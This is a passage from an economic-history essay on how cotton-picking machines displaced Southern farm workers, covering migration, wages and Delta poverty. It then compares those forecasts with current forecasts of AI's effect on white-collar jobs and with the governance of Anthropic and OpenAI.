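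Land values did not jump after the flood, so landowners apparently did not expect to profit from the new methods, which fits with their efforts to keep the old workforce. The total population of the flooded counties hardly changed, because white residents made up for the Black families who left. The planters lost a group of workers whom they had kept at low wages through threats, credit and limited protection. The flood is good evidence that planters mechanised when they lost those workers, but weaker evidence about a general shortage of workers.

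Yang (2024), in *Time to Accumulate*, tested the same idea on the much larger migration of 1940 to 1970. Comparing counties that lost many people with counties that lost few would not work, because machines may have driven the people out. Yang instead relied on migrants' tendency to follow earlier migrants. People from Mississippi had often taken the Illinois Central Railroad to Chicago, and many from Louisiana went to Los Angeles. If Los Angeles then attracted more newcomers than Chicago for local reasons, Louisiana counties would lose more people, whatever was happening on their farms. For 1,096 Southern counties, Yang combined the destinations of migrants before 1940 with the later growth of those destinations to measure how strongly the North attracted people from each county.

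A county with exposure one standard deviation above the mean lost an extra 3.7 percent of its people between 1940 and 1970. Compared with otherwise similar counties in the same state, it had 15 percent more tractors, 4.2 percent fewer farm workers and about the same farm output from 1970 to 2010. The figure for farm workers is only marginally significant, and Yang had to correct for the different path that farm employment in the exposed counties was already on before 1940.

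Yang counted tractors and combines, not cotton pickers, and nearly all of the outcomes date from after the cotton harvest was mechanized. The study also measures only differences between counties, so it would miss any rise in wages and machine use that the loss of workers caused across the whole South. It does show that the pull of distant cities could by itself lead Southern farmers to use more machinery, even without a flood.

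### Pull first, then push

Gavin Wright described the 1940s as a decade of pull and the 1950s as a decade of push, and the estimates fit that sequence better than they fit either theory alone. Grove and Heinicke concede that Peterson and Kislev's result may apply better to the years before 1949, when labour was scarce. In Day's model, labour also went from scarce to surplus around 1950. Wages followed the same sequence, rising steeply while the armed forces and factories were taking workers and falling once growers could buy a machine.

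Machines probably account for between a third and a half of the decline in hand picking after 1949. Lower estimates leave yields out of growers' demand for pickers, and higher ones may include some of the effect of factory wages. Falling cotton prices and the Soil Bank account for a large part of the rest in the South. Outside wages also mattered, but no study has measured their effect well enough to show whether they explain 5 percent of the decline or 25. All these figures refer to bales, and the studies behind them don't track whether pickers who lost the autumn harvest stayed in the county or left.

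Real farm wages had drifted back down after the First World War, and planters in 1945 could have expected the same. But picking pay stayed high because the workers who had left did not come back. If Peterson and Kislev are right that pay at that level was enough by itself to bring the picker into use, some of the people machines displaced in the 1950s lost their places because others had left for better work a decade earlier.

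## What became of the workers who left and those who stayed

The estimates of push and pull are based on counts of bales, so they don't show where the hand pickers went or how they lived afterwards. The forecasters of the 1930s worried about this as much as about the jobs. *Christian Century* expected Black drifters in the North, and the *Jackson Daily News* expected idle crowds in Mississippi.

### How many left, and when

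Black Southerners did move north in greater numbers than ever before. According to *Can you move to opportunity* (Derenoncourt 2022), about 1.5 million left the South between 1915 and 1930, in the first wave of the Great Migration, and four million left between 1940 and 1970. The share of Black Americans living in the South fell from nine in ten in 1910 to about half by 1970. People born in the 1920s were especially likely to leave. *The Great Migration of Black Americans from the US South* (Collins 2020) finds that 44 percent of Black Southerners born in that decade lived outside the region by 1980. Among white Southerners, the share never passed 23 percent for any decade of birth.

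Mechanical pickers do not explain the timing of the migration well. Chapel and Hung (2024) report in *The Great Migration's Impact on Southern Inequality* that the share of Black Southerners leaving the region rose to 8 percent in the 1920s, peaked at 14 percent in the 1940s, and then slowly declined. Most of the 1940s had passed before pickers were on sale. Jerome (2020) reports in *Lay Down the Shovel and Hoe* that 391,280 more people of all races moved out of Mississippi than moved in during that decade. The state's population fell by only 4,882, because births far outnumbered deaths.

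Grove and Heinicke cite Craig Heinicke's 1994 estimate that the picker alone explains at most a quarter of Black migration in the 1950s. Almost 1.5 million Black Southerners moved north in the 1940s, according to de Julian's *Economic Outcomes of the Great Migration in the U.S. South*, which leaves about 2.5 million for the next two decades. If half of those left in the 1950s, a rough calculation suggests that the picker alone would explain the migration of at most a little over 300,000 people. Wallace's informant had expected the picker's first effects to displace more than 2.5 million. The 300,000 excludes anyone who lost picking work and moved only as far as the nearest town, and anyone who left in the 1960s.

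### What the migrants gained and lost

Derenoncourt cites estimates that moving north nearly doubled migrants' wages compared with those of people who stayed. Displaced pickers could not count on gaining that much, because Southerners with more schooling were more likely to move. Grove and Heinicke also note that migrants rarely went straight from a farm to a factory, and many had already lived in a Southern town.

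They also earned much less than their white neighbours. According to Collins, Southern-born Black men in their forties had about two thirds of the income of white men born outside the South in 1950. Moving also harmed some migrants' health. Collins describes a study by Black and colleagues that compared people born near a railway line, who could leave more easily, with people born farther away. Migrants who lived to 65 were about ten percentage points less likely to reach 75 than they would have been if they had stayed.

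In the early 1970s, economists used census and survey records to study Black workers in Northern cities. They found that migrants from the South had found work and did at least as well as Black workers born in those cities, despite having less schooling. This was evidence against the view, held by many people by the 1960s, that the migrants had brought Southern poverty with them. *Christian Century* had predicted something close to that.

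The migrants' children did better than the children of those who stayed, though by less than the parents' wages would suggest. The University of Michigan's *The economic legacy of the Great Migration* (2018) describes a study that linked parents in the 1940 census to their grown children. The migrants' children were 11 percent more likely to graduate from high school and 11 percent less likely to be poor, but earned only about $1,000 a year more in 2017 dollars.

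Derenoncourt studied whether the arrival of so many migrants had changed Northern cities for a later generation of Black children, born in the 1980s, who grew up there. Comparing cities directly would mislead, because migrants may have chosen cities that were heading for trouble or prosperity anyway. She therefore predicted departures from conditions in each Southern county, such as how much of its land was in cotton, and assigned the predicted migrants to cities based on the routes earlier migrants had taken. Yang later applied the same method in the other direction.

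In cities where this method predicted a one-standard-deviation larger increase in the Black population, children from poor families grew up to earn about 11 percent less. Derenoncourt attributes 27 percent of today's gap in upward mobility between Black and white families in the urban North to the changes that followed the migration. White families left shared neighbourhoods and public schools. City governments spent more on police, but no more on education or health. Lost factory jobs can't be the whole explanation, because white men from poor families in the same cities suffered much less. By this generation, Black children raised in the North did no better than those raised in the South.

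These results describe the cities, and Derenoncourt says they do not measure the effect on the migrants' own descendants, who probably also gained from their grandparents' higher pay.

### Those who stayed while others left

When workers left a county, those who stayed could earn more. Chapel and Hung tested this for 1910–40, before the picker came into use. They used much the same method as Yang to isolate out-migration unrelated to local conditions. In a county ranked ten percentiles higher for out-migration, Black weekly wages were about 13 percent higher in 1940, while white wages hardly differed. The paper is a preliminary draft, and weekly wages are a poor measure of what croppers earned, since they were paid a share of the crop.

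De Julian, who used a similar method with wartime mobilisation in the North, found a smaller gain in the 1940s. Counties with out-migration ten percentage points higher had income growth 0.63 points higher, and their people had 0.72 more years of schooling.

Yang modeled the American economy during the period when machines took over the harvest and compared it with a version in which nobody could move from South to North between 1940 and 1970. In the model, migration had raised consumption per head by 3.2 percent in the South and lowered it by 0.4 percent in the North by 1970. The counties whose people had the most reason to leave also gained more factory jobs afterwards. The 3.2 percent gain is an average for everyone in the South, including planters, so it does not show whether former pickers benefited.

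Jung, another economist, is less positive about the cotton districts. In Jung's account, they fell behind economically only from the middle of the century, because mechanisation moved tenants with little schooling into local factories. Yang and Jung can both be right if the South gained from the people who left, while cotton districts suffered because the displaced tenants who stayed had been given so little schooling.

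### What happened to displaced farm hands

No study has followed individual cotton pickers after a machine replaced them. The closest substitute, French (2022) in *Essays in Labor Economics*, follows farm workers nationwide through the arrival of tractors and larger implements between 1910 and 1920. French linked men's census records over time and, like Boone and Wilse-Samson, compared flat counties with rugged ones. Before the tractor, rugged counties had been no less productive than flat ones.

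Hired hands were ten percentage points more likely to have left farming by 1920 in counties where farmers invested one standard deviation more. These men stayed in their home counties rather than moving to places with better prospects, and they tended to take worse-paid jobs than other men who left farming. Their sons earned less in 1940 than the sons of men who had left farming elsewhere, while the sons of farmers in the same counties earned more.

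French then used these results in a model and estimated that the machinery made about 84 percent of people better off over their lifetimes and 16 percent worse off. The losses came to 11 percent of the gains, and a fifth of the losses fell on children. The finding about sons is the weakest, since displaced fathers may have differed from other fathers in ways the census did not record. The men displaced in 1910–20 had an advantage over Delta pickers in the 1950s, because the First World War was creating jobs in the towns.

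### The Delta in the 1950s and 1960s

Some cotton workers, like Mae Bertha Carter, remembered being told to leave. Others left because there was no longer enough work. Grove and Heinicke repeat a story from the journalist David Halberstam about a planter who bought his first picker in 1948. The planter watched families who could no longer make a living go north, often in the middle of the night and without saying goodbye.

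Families who stayed lost harvest wages that had been a large part of their yearly income. At Mississippi's 1948 picking rate of $2.80 per 100 pounds, three people who each picked 130 pounds a day for sixty days earned about $655. In 1959, the median family income in the state was $1,444 for Black families and $4,209 for white families.

Those incomes appear in *Hungry Children* by Brenner, Coles and colleagues, which the Southern Regional Council, a civil rights organisation in Atlanta, published in 1967. Its introduction says that mechanisation had displaced over 200,000 farm labourers in Mississippi in twenty years. It does not explain the figure, which probably includes people who lost work to tractors, herbicides or idle land.

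Six doctors wrote the report, four of whom had examined children in six Mississippi counties that May. They found that almost every child had parasites and showed signs that the body was consuming its own tissue for lack of food. Many had untreated infections or badly healed fractures. Families lived on rice, biscuits and beans, and one mother said, "These children go to bed hungry and get up hungry." In the Delta, the planters' crops came almost up to the doorsteps, leaving no room for a garden or a pig.

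Many of these families had no income. Counties refused them welfare because the father was "able-bodied", and they had no money to buy food stamps. The doctors also wrote that local officials handed out aid with "obvious racial considerations in mind". A month earlier, civil rights activists including Fannie Lou Hamer had given similar testimony at a Senate hearing in Jackson. They blamed both the loss of jobs to cotton machinery and officials who withheld food stamps to stop people from voting, according to Not Even Past.

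The doctors saw children from a preschool programme for poor families, so their findings can't be applied to every Black child in Mississippi. They found the same conditions in two Delta counties, Humphreys and Leflore, and in four counties elsewhere in the state. Some of them had seen similar conditions in Appalachia, where cotton machinery cannot have been the cause. When the mechanical picker took away a source of income, county officials decided whether anything would replace it.

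### Public money for machines

In 1936 the plantation manager Oscar Johnston warned that a successful picker would be the death knell for tenants. But in the summer of 1947 he told a conference in Greenville that mechanisation had "never resulted in anything other than progress" for management, labour and the consumer. The planters, manufacturers and scientists in the audience then went to the publicly funded station at Stoneville to watch an engineer demonstrate twelve machines, two aeroplanes and a helicopter. Jerome, who describes the event, argues that planters promised shared prosperity but that only the region's elite got it.

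The federal government paid for much of the research on gins, plants and weed control that made the picker profitable, but Grove and Heinicke report that petitions for retraining or relocation help for displaced farm workers failed. They contrast this with the decades of aid that Congress later gave to workers who lost jobs to foreign trade. Farm workers also could not draw unemployment pay. The journalist Nick Kotz reported that in the 1960s Jamie Whitten, a Mississippi congressman and cotton planter who controlled the House subcommittee on farm spending, killed a programme to teach displaced Black farm workers to drive tractors.

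By April 1967, machines were picking about nine tenths of the American cotton crop, and displaced farm workers had some help. Senator Robert Kennedy visited Greenville that month and toured job-training classrooms and a cooperative farm for displaced workers, according to American Heritage.

Cost does not explain the delay well. French estimates that losses from earlier machinery equaled 11 percent of the gains. If the picker's losses were a similar share, the winners could have compensated the losers in full and kept most of the benefit. The people who lost were mostly Black Southerners whose states kept them from voting, and the planters who gained had seats on the committees.

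### Whether there was mass hardship

Matthews concludes that there was "no mass immiseration of sharecroppers in the Cotton South". He argues that the AAA had already loosened croppers' ties to the land and that the war then drew them into better-paid work, so the fields were largely empty when the picker arrived.

This is a fair account of the 1940s, but growers still needed many hand pickers at the end of the decade. They harvested 28.3 million acres in 1949, at about 273 pounds of lint an acre, and machines picked 6 percent of the crop. That left roughly 14.5 million bales to pick by hand. At 130 pounds a day, the work would have taken about 165 million days, compared with 115 million in the mid-1930s. Pickers would have had to gather 190 pounds a day to match the mid-1930s total. The eighteen Mississippi Delta counties that Jerome studied still had 607,741 people in 1950, only 7 percent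 fewer than in 1940.

Far fewer of these pickers were resident croppers than in 1930, and more were day labourers from the towns, who had no plot or share of the crop to fall back on. Matthews may therefore be right about sharecroppers in the strict sense, but his evidence on wages stops in 1948, before real pay for picking began its long fall.

It is hard to judge how much of the Delta's poverty in 1967 was new. The average sharecropper family there made about $122 in a year in the 1930s, when there was plenty of cotton to pick, and few of those families had a doctor either. But they could buy on credit at the landlord's store until the crop came in, because he needed them to pick it in October.

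## What the cotton forecast suggests about forecasts of AI and jobs

Two writers have used the cotton picker as a guide to what AI might do. Virginia Postrel, who has written a history of textiles, described in a 2018 column how slowly machines replace workers. She later reposted the column as PRINT's *Lessons From Cotton's Slow-Motion Robot Takeover*. In issue 15 of the magazine *Asterisk*, Matthews asked whether a company that automates work can protect the people it displaces. Postrel's argument is relevant to when AI might take over office work, and Matthews's to who would gain if it did.

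### Why the harvest took so long to automate

Near Lubbock, Texas, Postrel rode in the cab of a $700,000 cotton stripper that harvested 100 to 120 acres a day. Its owner no longer hired half a dozen extra hands each autumn. A retired farmer in the same town estimated that on a good day the machine harvested as much as a thousand people could by hand, but most hand pickers had left the fields decades earlier.

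Postrel attributes the delay to everything else that had to change first, including weed control, gins and the cotton plant itself. This fits the evidence on hoeing, but she says little about how cheap hand picking was.

A column by Frank Inman's great-granddaughter reprints a forecast that Inman, an Atlanta cotton broker, published in the *Saturday Evening Post* in 1928. In 1926, farmers in the Texas Panhandle had run short of pickers and built sleds with comb teeth that stripped the plants. One man with a sled could harvest twelve to fifteen bales a day at about $2 a bale, when the cheapest hand harvesting cost $17. Inman expected less and less cotton to be picked by hand and the crop to move west. He thought farmers would have to grow cotton that suited the machines or stop growing cotton.

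Inman was right on all three points, though the sled was not the machine that brought these changes about, and he gave no date. He saw that growers would change the cotton plant and the plantation to fit the machine, while most of the journalists who wrote about the Rusts eight years later imagined a machine that would fit into the existing plantation. Companies may likewise reorganise office work around what AI does well. AI could then replace workers without ever being able to do everything their old jobs involved.

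### The forecasts for office work

In 2025 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, warned that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Journalists were still reporting the forecast in November 2026, in different words. Ishtiaque (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Wipe Out 50% of White-Collar Jobs*, gave the same share and timeframe, but left "entry-level" out of the headline and wrote "disrupt" in the summary beneath it. Puri (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years*, wrote that AI could replace "some" of these jobs.

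Forecasts of AI and jobs can be misread, as could forecasts in 1936 that confused families with people. Half of entry-level white-collar jobs is far fewer than half of all white-collar jobs, and a job that AI disrupts may still exist afterwards. A 2025 forecast for the next one to five years ends in 2030, but someone who reads it in November 2026 may count to 2031. Charles Berry's five-year forecast of 1936 was at least specific enough to test, and it had failed by 1941.

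In September 2026, Anthropic published scenarios for American jobs under three levels of disruption. *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (Jassem, 2026) took its headline from the scenarios' figure of a one-in-five loss within four years. The country has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, according to a chart in *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), so a fifth would be about 6.4 million, or 1.6 million a year. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, or roughly 200,000 a year, and would have to fall about eight times as fast to reach that figure.

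Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, wrote in July 2026 that he and his colleagues "don't see significant impact of AI on the U.S. labor market". Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*, took this as a refutation of Amodei's forecast. McCrory's statement is only weak evidence against that forecast, because he was describing the present and Amodei was predicting the next few years. An economist who looked for the effect of picking machines on cotton workers in 1936 would also have found nothing, since the Rusts had built only ten machines.

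### Cost, reliability and the work left over

The cotton forecasters rarely compared the cost of the machine with the wages of the workers it would replace. In Mississippi in 1947, cotton left in the field and lower grades made up almost three fifths of the cost of picking by machine. For AI, the same comparison has to include the cost of checking its work and of mistakes nobody catches. An AI system that costs a few dollars to run can still cost more than a junior employee if a senior one must check everything it produces.

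Wages may also fall in response, which makes workers cheaper to keep. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026) compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, using records of how people used Claude. In the occupations that used AI most, it found a 6.7 percent decline in real wage growth after 2023 and no detectable effect on employment. It concluded that companies were gaining from AI through lower pay rather than smaller staffs, and estimated the loss at $28 billion a year across 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each.

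If they are right, these workers are like the hand pickers who stayed in the fields at a falling rate of pay. The details make that doubtful. The decline was 24.3 percent for service workers, while the highest earners showed no significant effect, which is strange for software used mostly at desks. Low-paid workers had also received unusually large raises during the labour shortage after the pandemic, and the end of that shortage could have produced the same figures without AI.

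Reliability outside demonstrations is harder to judge. The Rusts' first machine did far worse on a real row than on artificial stalks. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between tasks whose results are easy to verify, on which AI has improved rapidly, and open-ended tasks. They had AI agents carry out open-ended research and write it up, and expert reviewers rejected the papers. Original research is much harder than most of a new graduate's office work, so the result is better evidence about scientists' jobs than about the jobs in Amodei's forecast.

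Many jobs also include a step that AI has not taken over, just as cotton-picking machines did not take over hoeing. In a study of coding agents that Ars Technica reported on in October 2026 (quoted in AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire*, 2026), the agents produced more code, but the companies did not ship more software because people still had to review it. A planter who kept families to hoe in June had pickers in October at little extra cost. A company that keeps engineers to review code also has people who can write it, so it saves less by using AI than the gain in typing speed suggests.

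Once herbicides replaced hoeing by hand, planters in the Southeast mechanised the harvest within a decade. If AI becomes good enough to review code without an engineer, software companies could change just as abruptly after years of little apparent change.

### Who pays for adoption

A cotton-picking machine cost a planter thousands of dollars and worked for a few weeks a year, so small farms hired one or went without. An office can pay for AI by the month, and the developers' investors bear most of the capital cost. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates from Anthropic's share-offering documents that the company has raised $141 billion, still has $131 billion of it, and has committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing.

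This removes the obstacle that stopped most small cotton growers. It also makes adoption depend on a few companies still being able to pay for computing on that scale. Anthropic's commitments are about six times its cash, so it needs years of growing sales. If sales fall short, it may have to charge offices more.

### Other causes of the missing jobs

Sharecroppers were losing their places before planters could buy a picking machine, so a careful forecaster had to separate the machine's effects from those of federal policy and the Depression. Forecasters today have the same problem separating the effects of AI from other causes in job figures.

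The Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, published the most discussed estimate in November 2026. They projected white-collar employment from its growth between 2005 and 2019 and found that the country now has 1.5 million fewer such jobs than projected, according to Irwin and Brown. The researchers wrote that the missing workers had not lost jobs: "They're not being hired in the first place." They name AI as one possible cause, alongside higher interest rates and the end of the post-pandemic hiring boom.

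The gap is about 4.5 percent of the projected total, and its size depends on the projection. It would disappear if the projection assumed that white-collar employment would grow about two thirds of a percentage point a year more slowly after 2019 than before. The decline since April 2023 does not depend on a projection, but it began only months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, which is very early for AI to have changed how many people companies employed.

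Job advertisements give a slightly better clue. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of postings in the year to June 2026 was 3 to 8 percent below its 2021–26 average, while in the economy as a whole it hardly changed. This is what we would expect if AI were taking over beginners' work, but the drop is small compared with a forecast that half of the jobs will disappear.

The strongest evidence concerns recent graduates. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, compares college majors by how exposed they are to AI. For new graduates in the most exposed majors, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13 percent, partly because more of them took jobs in lower-paying sectors. For some of them, especially in computer science, the job market has been as hard as in a major recession, according to Palmer's *AI Created Recession-Like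 Job Market for Some New Grads* (2026).

By the wage test that economists applied to cotton pickers, a fall in both employment and pay means that employers wanted fewer of these graduates. But the test cannot separate the effects of AI from those of a slump in technology hiring, just as it could not separate the effects of the picking machine from those of the Soil Bank. Hill (2026), in *A Clearer Picture of AI and the College Job Market*, concludes that the new research strengthens the case that AI plays a part, but that the correction after the technology hiring boom is still a cause. Computer science graduates would have suffered from both, since the companies that had hired too many programmers were also among the first to use AI to write code.

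### Where office workers could go

Sharecroppers displaced in 1936 faced cities where employers had stopped hiring. Conditions are better now, since the rest of the American economy added 4.4 million jobs while white-collar employment was falling. It is harder to know whether people who lose office work can get jobs in the parts of the economy that are growing.

Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Workforce in motion*, a study from the consulting firm McKinsey, that the economy could create more jobs in the next decade than automation replaces. Even so, about 11 million workers in declining occupations may have to switch to a different one (the range is 6 to 16 million, depending on how fast employers automate). Only about one in seven of them, some 1.6 million, could move with little or no retraining, and almost half would have no established route into a new occupation.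 About 85 percent of the growing jobs require a credential or certificate, and many are in healthcare, construction and management.

Credential requirements may therefore keep displaced workers out of other jobs today, as poor schooling did for Delta field hands. A billing clerk who loses her job cannot become a nurse just by moving to another city. But she can earn a certificate in a year or two, while a forty-year-old Mississippi picker could not redo his childhood schooling.

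The workers McKinsey describes are also mostly different people from those in Amodei's forecast. More than 70 percent of the declining employment is in the lowest-paid two fifths of jobs, such as office support, retail and transport. The graduates' unemployment rate has passed 5 percent and is higher than that of the whole workforce for the first time in over thirty years, according to *The Changing College-to-Work Transition and The Rise of Precarious Graduates*, a call for articles from the Russell Sage Foundation. About 40 percent of the graduates work in jobs that do not need a degree, but AI did not create this problem, because the share has been about the same for decades.

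Workers who left farming could find other jobs because other kinds of work were expanding. Farming fell from over 40 percent of American jobs in 1880 to under 2 percent, while professional occupations grew from less than 15 percent a century ago to 45 percent, according to Forked Lightning's *To predict the future of work with AI, study the past*. AI developers now aim to automate those professional jobs. If they succeed, workers would be leaving the occupations that took in the descendants of farm families.

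### Slow diffusion against a forecast for 2027

Two groups of researchers published opposite expectations about AI on 10 November 2026. Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but at a pace set by how fast people and organisations change. Two of them had argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that AI resembles electricity and the internet, which were also transformative.

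The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects the change much sooner. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), all the forecasters think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

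Their main evidence is an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI probably accounts for roughly 80 percent of the acceleration. From this they calculate that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of this happening by November had been below 4 percent even in their most aggressive model. In August the same group had reported, in Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, that its dates had hardly moved and that it was somewhat more confident in them.

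A forecast that changes so much in a season should have a wide margin of error, but the direction of the error is informative. International Harvester's market researchers also had to keep raising their estimates once the company had a working machine. People who know a technology well can underestimate it as well as overestimate it.

The two groups are mostly forecasting different things. Lifland and colleagues forecast when AI could do the work, which is like forecasting when someone would build a reliable cotton picker. Kapoor and colleagues forecast when employers would use it. International Harvester had a good machine in 1942, and twenty-five years later machines picked nine tenths of the crop. On that precedent, both groups could be right. Even if AI could do all office work in 2027, people might still staff most offices in 2035.

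They disagree about whether AI that is better than the top experts at virtually every task would be held up in the same way. Growers needed a herbicide and a redesigned gin before the cotton picker was profitable, and the machine could not invent either. Such an AI presumably could invent its own equivalents, which would shorten much of the delay that Postrel describes. Kapoor and colleagues think this view ignores organisational and legal limits. In drug development, for example, AI may well speed up discovery, but trials on patients would still take years. This example is convincing for medicine but less so for a bank or an advertising agency, which can reorganise an office without waiting for patient trials.

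Law could slow AI more than it slowed the cotton picker. No state banned the picker, and Southern customs seem to have done little to delay it once it was profitable. Kapoor and colleagues point to bans on legal advice from AI and to resistance to self-driving cars. Many professions also require licences, and their members can use licensing boards to protect their jobs. Farm work never required a licence, and most sharecroppers had no political power to protect theirs.

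### Where the comparison with cotton breaks down

AI can spread without a new machine in each workplace. Harvesting the whole cotton crop would have taken tens of thousands of mechanical pickers, so factory output would have limited the speed of change even if planters had wanted to move faster. Office workers already have computers, and a developer can offer a new model to all of them on the same day. Data centre capacity also limits how fast AI can spread, but a developer can move that capacity from one industry to another overnight, whereas cotton pickers couldn't be used on corn.

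AI also improves much faster than the cotton picker did. The picker's basic design hardly changed, and a planter who bought one in 1948 had to buy a new machine to get a better one. An AI company's customers get the next model without replacing any equipment. A careful calculation that AI is not worth its cost for some job may therefore be out of date within months, while a similar calculation about cotton in Georgia held for a decade.

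The mechanical cotton picker did one task in one crop, so former pickers could take factory jobs that the machine couldn't do. AI can do parts of many occupations at once, so a bookkeeper who retrains as a paralegal may find that AI can do parts of that job too. This is the most serious weakness in any reassurance drawn from cotton, where rising demand for labour elsewhere did much to prevent a disaster.

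On the other hand, cotton may exaggerate the danger to jobs, because people do not buy much more of it when it gets cheaper. Forked Lightning uses healthcare as an example of the opposite. Americans live far longer than in 1900, and they have responded by spending more on their health, which took 5 percent of national income in 1960 and takes over 17 percent now. If AI makes software, legal help or teaching cheaper, customers may want so much more that employment holds up. How much demand will grow is the most important thing to know when forecasting jobs in a particular occupation, and also the hardest to measure.

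The newsletter also makes the case for long delays. Electric lighting had reached only 3 percent of American homes in 1899, almost two decades after Edison's patent, and factories got about half of their mechanical power from electricity only by the early 1920s. If generative AI's equivalent of Edison's power station came between 2014 and 2017, the same pattern would put widespread use decades away. But the estimate depends on the starting point, as it did in 1937, when William Ogburn's committee averaged the histories of older inventions.

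It also mocks a well-known 2013 forecast in which two Oxford researchers put 47 percent of American jobs at high risk of automation within "a decade or two". Eleven years later the country had 22 million more jobs. That growth is good evidence against predictions of mass unemployment by 2024, but it is a poor test of whether machines can do the jobs in question, because total American employment also grew while cotton-picking jobs were disappearing. In 1947, eleven years after the Stoneville demonstration, growers still had hardly any spindle pickers and the forecasts of 1936 looked foolish, but twenty years later machines picked almost the whole crop.

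The cotton forecasters were wrong about the date and the circumstances but almost completely right that hand picking would end. Someone who points out in 2026 that AI has not yet eliminated most office jobs is in the same position as someone who doubted the cotton forecast in 1947. The delay mattered to the pickers because the war created other work for many of them before the machine arrived. If AI came to do half of entry-level office work over twenty years, most people could adjust by retiring or choosing other careers, but five years would be too short for that.

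### The Rust Foundation, Anthropic and OpenAI

Matthews compares John Rust with Amodei, another engineer who tried to build his strong moral convictions into his company's governance. Matthews's main lesson is that "a company that loses can't achieve anything at all". The Rusts' promises didn't help displaced workers because International Harvester, which had made no promises, sold the machines.

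He thinks Anthropic has learned this, since it defends looser safety policies by arguing that stricter ones would make it lose its place in the market. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's share-offering documents the same way and says the company will slow its development only if the whole industry does. Robert Straus made the same objection in 1936 to the Rusts' plan for leases with conditions. Matthews concludes that if a company must win before it can do good, and good behaviour makes winning harder, it will give up much of the good behaviour on the way.

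The Rusts are an imperfect example, because their company would probably have failed even without its social plans. John Rust's licences eventually made him rich, but he never set up the fund for displaced sharecroppers. A promise to share future profits is more reliable if someone other than the inventor already holds the right to them.

Anthropic and OpenAI have each given up part of that right, in different ways. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) also describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake and choose a majority of the board. The trust's shares carry no economic rights, so it has a say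 in how the company is run but receives no money that it could spend on displaced workers.

The trust's control has limits too. Once the shares are on sale, Anthropic's seven founders will hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters that go to stockholders, and Mowshowitz concludes that they and the employees together can overrule the trust. Before the offering, the trust could fill four of the seven board seats but had left one vacant, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). That left three directors chosen by the trust and three others, and Amodei, as chief executive, could break a tie.

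OpenAI is closer to what the Rusts had in mind. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls the company that sells the products, according to OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone*. The foundation owns about 26 percent of the company and will receive more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after fifteen years, according to Neowin's *OpenAI cements new corporate structure for long-term AGI mission*. It can also halt the release of a model, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain. At the end of 2025 its shares and rights to shares were worth about $167 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026).

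| | Rust Foundation, as planned in 1938 | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | OpenAI Foundation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stake in the company | All the stock and patents | Shares with no economic rights | About 26 percent, and rights to more |
| Control | Sole owner | Chooses a majority of the board | Appoints the board; can halt a release |
| Money for displaced workers | All profits, for relief, retraining and research | None from its shares | Grants for a much broader mission |
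| What happened | Never received the stock | Operating, with one board seat empty in October 2026 | Operating, with $41 million in grants in 2025 |

Critics dispute whether OpenAI's nonprofit got enough in the company's restructuring. Mowshowitz argued at the time that a fair price would have left it with over half of the company, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, objects to a special share that lets the Foundation keep control of the board even if it sells its whole stake. That arrangement has an advantage for displaced workers, since the Foundation can sell shares to fund grants without giving up its say over the company.

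The OpenAI Foundation has so far given away very little of its money. It gave $41 million in 2025, about 0.025 percent of the roughly $167 billion it held at the end of the year. In the eight months to December 2026 it approved a further $1 billion and paid out several hundred million of that, according to a Chinese account of its tax filing, 金融界's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构，截至2025年底资产价值约1670亿美元* (2026). Divided among the 11 million workers who McKinsey thinks may have to change occupation, $1 billion is about $90 each, and the foundation's entire holding would be about $15,000 each.

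The Rust Foundation could never have matched that, since even the savings on the entire national crop would have given it only about $45 a year for each displaced family. But its articles required it to help sharecroppers and farm labourers. OpenAI's Foundation exists to ensure that advanced AI benefits all of humanity, and it can fulfil that purpose without paying anything to laid-off clerks.

### Insurance then and now

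John Rust wanted governments to put part of the picker's profits into social insurance and to build up rural industries that would hire displaced workers. Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents on the economy, made a similar proposal in November 2026. Irwin and Brown report that he wants to use revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services. He prefers this to cash payments, they write, because a tight job market gives workers a choice of offers. His plan would draw on gains across the economy, so unlike Rust's, it would not depend on one inventor's company staying solvent.

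Postrel also warns supporters of a universal basic income that government cheques can keep people in declining towns. The Delta is poor evidence for that, because many families stayed there without them. Lack of schooling, money and contacts kept people in place at least as firmly as any cheque could have.

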